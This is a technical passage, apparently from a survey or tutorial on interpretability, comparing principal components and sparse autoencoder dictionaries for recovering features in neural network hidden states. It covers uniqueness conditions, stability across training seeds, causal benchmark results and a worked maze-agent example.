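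Ordering directions by variance does not help when the variances are equal. Other statistics might still distinguish two variables from their mixtures if the variables have distinctive distributions. But if the variables are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the density of a state depends only on its length. Rotating the axes then does not change the distribution, so the original variables cannot be identified from any number of recorded states.

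In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) find the missing information in how observations depend on the variables. They study world models, networks that learn to represent their surroundings by predicting what comes next. Earlier theory showed that training one type, which predicts its own future representation without reconstructing the observation, recovers a Gaussian world state up to an unknown rotation. One learned number may then mix the positions of a cup and a knife, so a robot that changes it to move the cup would also move the knife.

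The method counts the observed quantities that each variable affects, which are called the variable's footprint. If one variable affects quantities 1 and 2 and another affects 3 and 4, there are four dependencies. Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees makes each new variable affect all four quantities, for a total of eight dependencies.

| Footprint of the first variable | Footprint of the second | Dependencies before rotation | Dependencies after |
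|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 4 | 4 |

DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every variable, up to order and sign, if no two footprints are identical and the effects on a given observation do not systematically cancel. One footprint may overlap or even contain another. Since the number of dependencies has no useful gradient, the practical version minimises the sum of the absolute slopes, which it estimates by local regressions.

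On synthetic data with nested footprints, the method recovered the variables almost perfectly, while PCA and two other rotation methods left them mixed. For networks trained on images, it matched a reference method that chose the rotation using the true variables. When two footprints were identical, it recovered the plane of the two variables but not the individual variables, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered worlds.

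A similar method could separate the maze agent's cue from its step counter if they affect different observations, but it could not separate the two copies of the cue, because both represent the same variable in the environment.

### One state with two sparse codes

Learned dictionaries avoid the free rotation by requiring each state to use only a few atoms. Let D be the table of atoms, with one atom in each column, and x a state. The sparse coding problem is to find the codes z that

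minimise ‖x − Dz‖ subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ m,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of codes that are not zero. Dictionary learning has to find D as well, from many states. A sparse autoencoder speeds this up with a small encoder that computes the codes directly instead of searching for them. In the popular TopK version, the encoder keeps the m largest codes and sets the rest to zero.

In the earlier three-atom dictionary for the maze, a preference for few active atoms was enough to choose among the possible codes, but sometimes it is not. Take states of two numbers and the four atoms

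d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

The state (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5d₃ + √5d₄. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, so a limit on the number of atoms cannot distinguish them. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients would select the second, whose sum is 4.47 instead of 6. But that only shows which code has the smaller sum, and adding a fifth atom along (1, 1) would reduce the sum further, to 4.24.

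A classical condition on the dictionary's spark rules out such ties. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, meaning one in which some atom is a weighted sum of the others. Wang and colleagues explain that if the spark exceeds 2m, every code with at most m active atoms is unique. If two different such codes z and z′ gave the same state, then D(z − z′) would be 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, some set of at most 2m atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition.

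In the example, the spark is 3 because no two atoms are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, but codes with two need not be. More generally, an overcomplete dictionary for states of d numbers has a spark of at most d + 1, so the guarantee can cover at most d/2 active atoms. The maze agent's state has three numbers, so the guarantee can cover only one active atom, although the state at the junction holds both a cue and a step count. The guarantee can cover more active atoms in larger networks, but computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general.

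### Restricted isometry

The spark condition concerns exact reconstruction, which real dictionaries do not achieve. The restricted isometry property also covers small errors. It requires that, for every code z with at most 2m active atoms,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Any 2m atoms must therefore be nearly perpendicular, and δ measures how far they are from exactly perpendicular. If δ is below 1, no nonzero code with at most 2m active atoms can produce the zero state, so the spark exceeds 2m. If two codes with m active atoms both rebuild a state to within ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ), which is about 2.1ε for δ = 0.1 and 20ε for δ = 0.99.

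Checking the property directly is infeasible because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with 40 active at a time has more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) relax the property by considering only sets formed by pooling the active atoms of two actual states. This version can be measured, and they use it to prove both a negative and a positive result.

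The negative result, Theorem 3.2, generalises the four-atom example. There is a dictionary for which every sparse encoder has an alternative that is just as sparse, satisfies the same limit on reconstruction error, and activates different atoms for some states. So even if every training run produced the same atoms, two runs could produce encoders that activate different atoms for the same state. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist. The one in the proof has all its atoms in a subspace with as many dimensions as there are active atoms, which is unlikely in a trained dictionary.

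Theorem 3.6 gives conditions under which two sparse autoencoders must nearly agree on both atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. Both must reconstruct the states accurately and satisfy the relaxed isometry condition. The active atoms must also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the codes for each combination must spread over a region of positive volume. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the volume assumption after finding an error while formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The theorem does not cover the maze agent's cue, because a variable that is always +1 or −1 fills no volume.

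### Features that always occur together

Theorem 3.6 also requires that no two atoms always occur together, and the four atoms show why. If a network really uses d₁ and d₂, with independently varying strengths, but always activates both, then d₃ and d₄ can rebuild every state just as well, also with two active atoms. States in which only one feature is active, such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), distinguish the two pairs, because the true pair needs only one atom for each state, while d₃ and d₄ need two.

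*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that if two features always occur together, reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without additional assumptions. These might concern how the codes are distributed or come from outside the hidden states, as in DSReg.

The two copies of the cue are an extreme case because they are also always equal. As in the three-atom example, sparsity then favours b over separate atoms for a and n, so a dictionary finds the encoding direction, just as PCA does when the variances differ. If the copies sometimes disagreed, for instance because the agent updated only one, the recorded states could reveal two separate features.

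### Hierarchies and splitting

One feature may occur only alongside another, even if the other sometimes occurs alone. For example, a "labrador" feature occurs only with "dog", but "dog" can occur without "labrador". Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary cannot keep two such features as separate atoms, assuming the usual objective of reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of non-negative codes.

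Dorrell's condition restricts the angle θ between two atoms. It uses the second atom's codes, centred on their average and scaled so that the lowest value is −1. −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of these values that occur when the first atom is inactive. When the "dog" atom is inactive, the "labrador" atom is always inactive too, so its only value is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical.

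Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose 15% of states represent a dog that is not a labrador and equal w₁, 5% represent a labrador and equal w₁ + w₂, and the rest are zero. The atoms w₁ and w₂ reconstruct every state exactly, and their codes sum to 0.25 on average. The atoms w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 also reconstruct every state exactly, but their codes sum to only 0.22 on average. A penalty on the sum of the codes therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "dog" atom w₁ is inactive for labradors, an effect researchers call absorption.

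The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B. An atom for words beginning with S was inactive on the word "short", but an atom specific to that word was active. Ablating the specific atom reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other atom had an effect above 0.5. A researcher who took the first atom for the model's complete representation of the letter would have missed the specific atom's effect.

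Making the dictionary larger does not solve the problem. The maze state (1, 1, 5) has a code of 1.41 for b and 5 for k, a total of 6.41. A single atom pointing at the state needs a code of only 5.20. With enough atoms, the dictionary with the smallest total code therefore has separate atoms for combinations such as "cue +1 after five steps", and none for the cue itself. Dorrell shows that, in general, the optimal dictionary moves towards one atom for each ray of data as the number of atoms grows, with rays measured from a central point that training also chooses.

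Dorrell also checked a trained dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of atoms. The same dictionary did violate the condition on computer code and on French and German text, where features that had been separate became nested. Passing the check is evidence that the atoms suit the dictionary's training data, but not that the network uses them, because the condition follows from the dictionary's own objective.

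### Correct atoms with incorrect codes

Features can also mask one another when too many are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel and the state is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with atoms that match these directions exactly returns the codes 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It rebuilds the state perfectly, but the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

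A better encoder would not help with this state alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same two numbers. Cui and colleagues prove that the correct solution is the unique optimum in the limit where features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. They assume that no two feature directions have a positive dot product and that the dictionary has exactly one atom per feature. Ordinary practice is far from this limit, since dictionaries for language models often use dozens of atoms per state.

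### Whether training finds the solution

Training may not reach the optimum even when it is unique. Wang and colleagues generated states of 80 numbers, each from five of 100 random atoms, a setup where the spark condition holds with high probability. They then trained ordinary TopK autoencoders from ten random sets of starting weights. The average cosine between matched learned and true atoms was only 0.48. Between atoms matched across pairs of runs, it was 0.57.

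Their version adds the switching-off procedure that recovers principal components, which gives the atoms a definite order. It raised these figures to 0.81 and 0.66 and cut the reconstruction error from 0.026 to 0.007. The ordinary runs had therefore stopped well short of the best solution, and much of their disagreement came from training rather than from a tie between equally good solutions. The benefit was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where the earliest atoms were more stable than those of the methods it builds on, but the atoms were less stable on average.

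Larger dictionaries can differ far more between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with 131,000 atoms on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared 30% of their atoms. They found similar differences in three language models and several kinds of autoencoder. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the codes were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the state, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

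Nelson and colleagues tried to make TopK autoencoders more repeatable with three changes. They first allowed negative codes, so that a variable like the cue needs one atom instead of an opposite pair. They then added a penalty on atoms that violate the relaxed isometry condition, and called the result an identifiable sparse autoencoder, or iSAE. The third change was an encoder that refines the codes in five steps. They tested all of these versions on synthetic states with known atoms and on states from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time.

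The table compares runs from different seeds. "Atoms" is the average cosine between matched atoms. "Active sets" is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: active sets | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: active sets | Pythia: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
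| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic states, the final version is almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia, it has the lowest reconstruction error but is slightly less repeatable than the ordinary autoencoder. Simply allowing negative codes worked best there. No version improved on TopK in both accuracy and repeatability on either Pythia or an image model. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same atoms. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from the difficulty of training, but the dictionary may also be too small to represent the states properly.

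The Pythia results also support the distinction between atoms and codes. For ordinary TopK, the matched atoms have an average cosine of 0.81, but two runs agree on only about 23 of the 40 atoms active in a typical state (an overlap of 0.398).

### Are well-trained dictionaries stable enough?

Some researchers think these worries are exaggerated. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2025) hold that TopK dictionaries are stable if their atoms are compared by cosine. Wang and colleagues cite a supporting theorem from the same work. According to the theorem, if a TopK autoencoder has exact sparsity and no reconstruction error, its spark is more than twice the number of active atoms, so its features are unique.

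The theorem requires that decoding a sparse code into a state and then encoding that state returns the original code. If this holds for every sparse code, no two of them can produce the same state. Perfect reconstruction of the recorded states is a weaker condition, as the four-atom dictionary shows, and trained autoencoders do not reconstruct their states perfectly.

The experimental evidence for stability is stronger. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries of 3,072 atoms from different seeds. For 94% of the atoms in the first, the second had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The 30% found by Paulo and Belrose may be lower partly because their dictionaries were over forty times larger, but the studies also differ in other ways.

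A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a large hidden state, but it allows an angle of 45 degrees. The maze agent's readout and encoding directions have a cosine of 0.71, so they would count as the same atom under a threshold of 0.7.

Thresholds can also make a dictionary look less stable than it is. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries from three seeds in a synthetic setting with known features. They scored each feature by its highest absolute cosine with any atom and counted it as recovered if the score reached a standard threshold. This threshold depends on how similar the true features are, and is about 0.91 if the closest two have a cosine of 0.3. 55% of the features were recovered in some seeds but not others, while the average score varied by at most 0.0054 across seeds.

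Some of the 55% may be features whose labels changed even though their scores barely did, such as a feature that scores 0.92 in one run and 0.90 in the next. Even so, a claim that a dictionary has recovered a particular feature could be true for one seed and false for another, and the average would not show this. Tajfar and Tajfar also derived guarantees that a feature's status survives a given change in the dictionary, but the dictionaries changed too much between seeds for these guarantees to be useful for any feature.

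Another defence is that the unstable atoms matter less. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues summarise, the atoms that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. They were also concentrated in subspaces that did reappear, as if each run had used different axes for the same plane. This is the same problem PCA has with equal variances, and it suggests comparing subspaces when individual atoms differ between runs.

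However, dictionaries can be repeatable for uninteresting reasons. Shi and colleagues describe one type of dictionary that appeared stable because every run started at the same point. With independent starting points, its special constraint gave no advantage. They also describe dictionaries trained only to preserve a network's output, whose atoms differed from seed to seed. This is expected from the null-space argument, because such training does not determine directions that have no effect on the output.

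Even an atom that recurs across all seeds at one dictionary size can break into parts at another. Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, with 2,304 atoms, on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary. The smaller dictionary explained about 55% of the variance in the original atoms, using around four of its atoms to reconstruct each one. Many of the original atoms may therefore be combinations of simpler ones, although the researchers tested only the atoms' directions, not how the network uses them.

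Stable atoms are reasonable candidates for testing, and an atom that appears in only one run deserves more suspicion. Nelson and colleagues treat repeatability as a minimum requirement, because two conflicting dictionaries cannot both be the one true description of a network. But repeatability does not show that the network uses a direction. If the maze agent's step counter has a variance of 4, PCA will return k first and b second every time, and a small sparse dictionary may find b just as reliably. Neither method uses the action score, so running them again would not reveal that the agent reads a.

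## Principal components and dictionaries compared by causal tests

Interventions let us compare principal components and learned dictionaries on evidence that neither method uses, but a single score may still provide little information. In the maze, PCA can return the encoding direction b, while the raw coordinates of the state include the readout direction a without any analysis. A benchmark based on interchange would give a and b the same score.

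### Fewer patches on the two-name task

An early comparison favoured dictionaries. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-410M and tested them on the task of choosing between two names. They changed the correct name in a sentence, say from Bob to Vanessa, and ran the model on both versions. Then they transferred the codes of chosen atoms from the altered run to the original one. If cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are the codes of atom dⱼ in the original and altered runs, the patched state is

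x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ,

where the sum covers only the chosen atoms. Anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays as it was in the original run.

The researchers used an automated search over 50 sentences to choose the order in which to add atoms. After each addition, they measured how far the model's predictions still were from those in the altered run. They did the same with principal components. At layer 11, the dictionaries needed fewer patches and smaller changes to the state than PCA to bring the predictions equally close. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity itself seems to matter. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the states less accurately and could not bring the predictions as close, no matter how many atoms were patched.

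The number of patches measures how concentrated a change is, not whether each atom represents one variable. Suppose two maze runs differ in both the cue and the step count. A single atom along the difference between their states would transfer the whole change in one patch, while b and the step-counter direction k would need two. The single atom would score better even though it mixes two variables that b and k keep separate.

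### Changing one attribute and preserving the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that penalises this kind of mixing. It covers attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and three other types of entity. To test a proposed "continent" feature, for example, a researcher replaces its value in the hidden state at the last token of "Paris" with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The cause score is the share of cases in which the model now gives Asia as the continent. The isolation score is the share in which its answers about other attributes, such as the language, stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

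Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B. They used a linear classifier to select the PCA components and dictionary atoms for each attribute. The table also includes a learned mask that selects which raw coordinates to replace, and distributed alignment search (DAS).

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Whole-state patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
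| Learned mask over raw coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained for cause and isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The dictionary beats PCA by about 8 to 9 points, even though its reconstruction loses some of the state and PCA's does not. However, an intervention that changed nothing would score about 50% (0% for cause and 100% for isolation), and neither the dictionary's atoms nor the principal components isolate the attributes well enough to beat that score.

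### The MIB benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources on more tasks and added raw coordinates as a third. For each variable, they trained a mask to choose which coordinates, principal components or atoms to interchange. They then measured how often the model gave the answer that the proposed variable predicted. Each table cell gives this percentage, averaged across layers, first for Gemma-2 2B and then for Llama-3.1 8B.

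| Variable | Raw coordinates | PCA | SAE | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, answer | 82, 85 | 78, 84 | 70, 74 | 88, 88 | 63, 68 |
| Science questions, position of answer | 63, 69 | 64, 72 | 54, 55 | 76, 74 | 43, 47 |
| Colour questions, answer | 84, 86 | 57, 65 | 73, 80 | 95, 94 | 61, 77 |
| Colour questions, position of answer | 63, 66 | 52, 53 | 51, 58 | 77, 77 | 44, 46 |
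| City, continent | 66, 68 | 63, 62 | 64, 64 | 75, 75 | 48, 53 |
| City, country | 53, 53 | 47, 48 | 49, 50 | 57, 58 | 49, 47 |
| City, language | 54, 58 | 50, 53 | 53, 55 | 62, 63 | 45, 47 |
| Two-digit addition, the carried 1 | 33, 47 | 32, 37 | 32, 38 | 31, 54 | 29, 35 |

PCA scores 8 to 17 points higher than the dictionaries on the science questions, but the dictionaries score higher on all the city attributes, though only by 1 to 3 points. Half of the city tests require the answer to change and half require it to stay the same, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. Both PCA and the dictionaries score roughly that for a city's country.

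The dictionaries' largest leads, 15 and 16 points, are on the answers to the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues had only about 100 examples of these questions and suspect that this made the principal components inaccurate. The dictionaries were public ones that other researchers had already trained, which is a practical advantage when data are scarce. But this result is weak evidence that atoms match the model's variables better than accurately estimated components would.

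Raw coordinates beat the dictionaries in all 16 comparisons and beat PCA in 14. Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither PCA nor the dictionaries generally improve on raw coordinates. Individual coordinates still may not represent the variables, since the mask can combine many of them. DAS beat raw coordinates in 15 of the 16 comparisons, partly because it is trained directly to succeed in the test.

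### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

If training a dictionary finds the model's features, then preventing part of it from learning should do a lot of damage. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. An autoencoder's decoder is the part that holds the atoms. The study compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

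- In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms stay at random values while the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each atom can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions used to compute the codes stay random, while the activation thresholds and the atoms learn.

The best restricted versions scored close to the trained dictionary on three tests. In the interpretability test, a language model described an atom from texts that activated it, and a second model used the description to guess which other texts would activate it. The restricted version scored 0.87 and the trained one 0.90. In sparse probing, which uses a single atom to detect a concept such as sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In causal editing, which uses the RAVEL score with a learned mask over atoms, they were 0.73 and 0.72.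 Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

No restricted version achieved all three results. The next table shows averages over three training runs at layer 12 for BatchTopK, which keeps the largest codes across a batch of states.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
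| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the version with a frozen decoder, but probing uses only the codes, and the encoder that computes them was trained without restriction. The same is true of the interpretability test, where the score of 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen version. The version with a frozen encoder is a stricter control for both tests. It scored 0.638 on probing, and only about 30% of its atoms had an interpretability score above 0.7. The 0.638 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because with tens of thousands of atoms to choose from, a researcher can find some that happen to track a concept.

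The tie in causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its atoms cannot match arbitrary features, because the probability that any random starting direction has a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but atoms can still learn more than it suggests. An atom can be 0.8 times its random direction plus 0.6 times a feature's direction. Its cosine with the feature is then about 0.6, nearly thirty times the 0.02 typical of random directions in a state of 2,304 numbers. If the output responds only to that feature, adding the atom has about 60% of the effect of adding the feature, and almost all of that comes from the learned part.

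Editing scores also fell as the restriction tightened, from 0.728 at a minimum cosine of 0.8 to 0.712 at 0.9 and 0.681 at 0.95. The score was 0.562 when the same kind of random atoms could not move at all. Making no edit would score about 0.5, so the trained dictionary gained 0.22 over that level and the frozen atoms only 0.06. Learning the directions clearly helped, even though the atoms did not have to move far.

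### What a tied score can mean

Two dictionaries may tie because they are equally good or because the test cannot distinguish them. The trained and soft-frozen dictionaries may be similar. They started from the same random directions, and in one ordinary training run the atoms still had cosines near 0.8 with their starting directions after 10% of the training steps. The soft-frozen restriction may therefore have ruled out little of what ordinary training would have done.

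The experiment is also too small to show that the two are equally good. Their editing scores had standard deviations of 0.049 and 0.038 over three runs. The difference between the averages is therefore uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, which is almost half of the trained dictionary's advantage over doing nothing.

At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. The trained and random dictionaries nearly tied there because none of them did much better than leaving the hidden state unchanged. Across all the sites and restricted versions, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons and 21 of 30 probing comparisons. The remaining comparisons do not show that the trained and random dictionaries are equal, especially where every score was close to 0.5.

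A mask that can select several atoms creates another kind of tie. Suppose a dictionary for the maze agent contains the perpendicular directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), neither of which is the encoding or readout direction. When the cue changes from −1 to +1, interchanging along each direction separately changes the action score by 2.24 and −0.24, respectively. Interchanging along both moves the state from (−1, −1, 5) to (1, 1, 5) and changes the score by 2, exactly as interchanging along b does. A test that scores the selected set would therefore give this dictionary the same result as one containing b. It would show that the set contains the cue, but not that any single atom represents it.

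Testing the atoms one at a time would distinguish these two dictionaries, but a dictionary containing atom a would still tie with one containing atom b. Two dictionaries with equal scores may contain dissimilar atoms, so a researcher can also compare the directions directly.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the restricted versions alongside every new kind of dictionary, on the same data and with several seeds, and examining the gap between the two on each test separately. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

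### Recovering 3,200 known features

Synthetic states allow a more direct check, because the correct features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated states of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary 3,200 atoms and set it to use 20 on average, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

They compared four types of sparse autoencoder: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each atom), and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size).

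When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the states contained enough information to identify the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other methods failed.

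The researchers then gave the features very different frequencies, from about three in a million states to one in 16. Although all four types explained about 71% of the variance, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

A dictionary can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features, because most features rarely occur. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for about 50% to 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The missing features matter little for average reconstruction, but they may matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

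TopK also recovered features best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active atoms, the average cosine between each true feature and its closest atom was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 to 0.499 for the others. But when Korznikov and colleagues repeated the frozen-part comparison with TopK on real states from Gemma, the restricted versions again came close to the trained one. So TopK's success on synthetic states does not guarantee that it finds a language model's features.

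### Fifteen dictionaries in an astronomical model

A comparison outside language models used steering instead of interchange. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies AION-1, a model trained on telescope images, spectra and catalogues of astronomical objects. One of its inputs is a map showing where survey software has detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%, although the image had not changed.

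Kendiukhov tried to reverse this drop by adding a vector to the model's 768-dimensional state at the sixth of twelve blocks. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness estimate that the vector restores. One vector was the difference between the average states with correct and shifted maps. Others came from principal components or from the dictionary atoms whose activity differed most between the two conditions. All vectors, including a random control, had the same length.

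The dictionaries had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 atoms, with 16, 32 or 64 active at a time. Kendiukhov trained one dictionary for each of the nine combinations. Each size with 32 active atoms also had two more dictionaries, trained with different seeds.

| Source of the steering vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 dictionaries | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
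| PCA with 16 components | 68.1% |
| PCA with 32 components | 72.4% |
| PCA with 64 components | 73.4% |

Every dictionary beat the random control, so all of them captured something related to the output. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference of means, which takes a single subtraction. Only one dictionary beat PCA when PCA used as many components as the dictionary had active atoms. That dictionary had 32,768 atoms, about 90% of which were never active.

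The random seed also had a large effect. Three dictionaries with 2,048 atoms and 32 active at a time recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. This spread of 18.4 percentage points is larger than the 12.1-point gap between the median dictionary and the difference of means. A researcher who trained a single dictionary could easily get an unrepresentative result. Some of the variation may come from the hardware, because repeated training runs on it did not give exactly the same results, but anyone using the method on that hardware would face the same problem.

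Reconstruction quality did not help identify the useful dictionaries. One with 8,192 atoms and 32 active left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 24.2% for 32 principal components, yet it recovered 31.5% of the brightness estimate, while the components recovered 72.4%. Across all 15 dictionaries, the correlation between unexplained variance and recovery was about 0.33, so if anything, the dictionaries that reconstructed the states less accurately were slightly better for steering.

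These results are good evidence about which vectors steer well, but weaker evidence about how the model stores the information. Steering with vectors of equal length favours directions close to the readout direction, so the encoding direction would score lower in this comparison even if a researcher had identified it perfectly.

Kendiukhov selected atoms with large differences in activity, which may also have put the dictionaries at a disadvantage. Such a difference shows that an atom responds to the shifted map, but the output may hardly depend on that atom. Selecting atoms by their measured effect on the output could have produced better vectors. The study also tested only one layer, so the ranking may not hold in other layers.

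### What principal components cannot represent

Principal components are perpendicular, so a state cannot have more of them than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis, which motivated Cunningham and colleagues, holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This can work if only a few features are active at once.

The limitation appears even in two dimensions. Suppose a network has three features along

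f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

and that exactly one is active at a time, equally often and always with strength 1. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no reason to prefer any pair of axes. Even if it happened to return f₁, its other component would be (0, 1), which matches neither f₂ nor f₃. A dictionary can have one atom for each feature.

When f₂ is active and f₁ is not, ablating the direction of f₁ still changes the state from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87). A dictionary with the correct atoms and codes assigns f₁ a code of zero in this state, so removing its contribution changes nothing. The codes therefore distinguish an active feature from an inactive one whose direction overlaps with the state. PCA cannot make this distinction because it measures only how far the state lies along each component.

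Cunningham and colleagues also found that language models could describe what activated a dictionary's atoms more accurately than what activated principal components. The advantage was large in the early layers of Pythia-70M and small in the last one. Such descriptions make it easier to decide which directions to test, but they are not causal evidence.

A difference of means requires examples already sorted by the variable of interest, and DAS requires a proposed variable and the answers it predicts. A dictionary can suggest variables that nobody has thought to label, as with the atom for provocative text that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found. RAVEL, MIB and the AION-1 study all start with a variable the researchers had already chosen, so they do not measure how well dictionaries or principal components help find unlabeled variables.

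## Directions in memory that the agent reads later

At the junction, the maze agent's unread copy of the cue has no effect on its score. But an agent carries memories for use at later steps, and a test that stops at the current action cannot detect what those steps will use. Suppose the corridor continues to a second junction, where the agent has to turn the same way again. On the way there, its hidden state changes by the rule

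(h₁, h₂, h₃) → (h₁ + h₂, 0, h₃).

The update adds the second number to the first, sets the second to zero and leaves the step counter unchanged. The action score is again the first number. In a run where the cue was −1, the state goes from (−1, −1, 5) to (−2, 0, 5), so the scores at the two junctions are −1 and −2.

The table shows the effect of one interchange at the first junction, with a source run whose state there is (1, 1, 5).

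| Part replaced | State at first junction | Change in first score | State at second junction | Change in second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, the readout direction | (1, −1, 5) | 2 | (0, 0, 5) | 2 |
| b, the encoding direction | (1, 1, 5) | 2 | (2, 0, 5) | 4 |
| Halfway between a and b | (1.41, 0, 5) | 2.41 | (1.41, 0, 5) | 3.41 |
| n, the unread copy | (−1, 1, 5) | 0 | (0, 0, 5) | 2 |
| k, the step counter | (−1, −1, 5) | 0 | (−2, 0, 5) | 0 |
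| Whole state | (1, 1, 5) | 2 | (2, 0, 5) | 4 |

Directions a and b still have equal effects at the first junction, but at the second, b has twice the effect of a, as much as patching the whole state. The copy n, which looked irrelevant, now has as large an effect as a. Only the step counter has no effect at either junction, and it would still have none if the source run had a different count.

Together, the two scores identify b. Interchange along a unit vector d changes the second score by 2(d₁ + d₂)², which equals 4 only if d lies along b. This is because the second score depends on the sum of the two copies. Its readout direction, traced back to the first junction, is (1, 1, 0)/√2, the same as the encoding direction.

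Ablation supports the same conclusion. Ablating a leaves half of the memory, and the remaining copy still produces a second score of −1. Ablating b makes both scores 0. Erasing the cue therefore requires ablating b, although a is enough to control the first turn.

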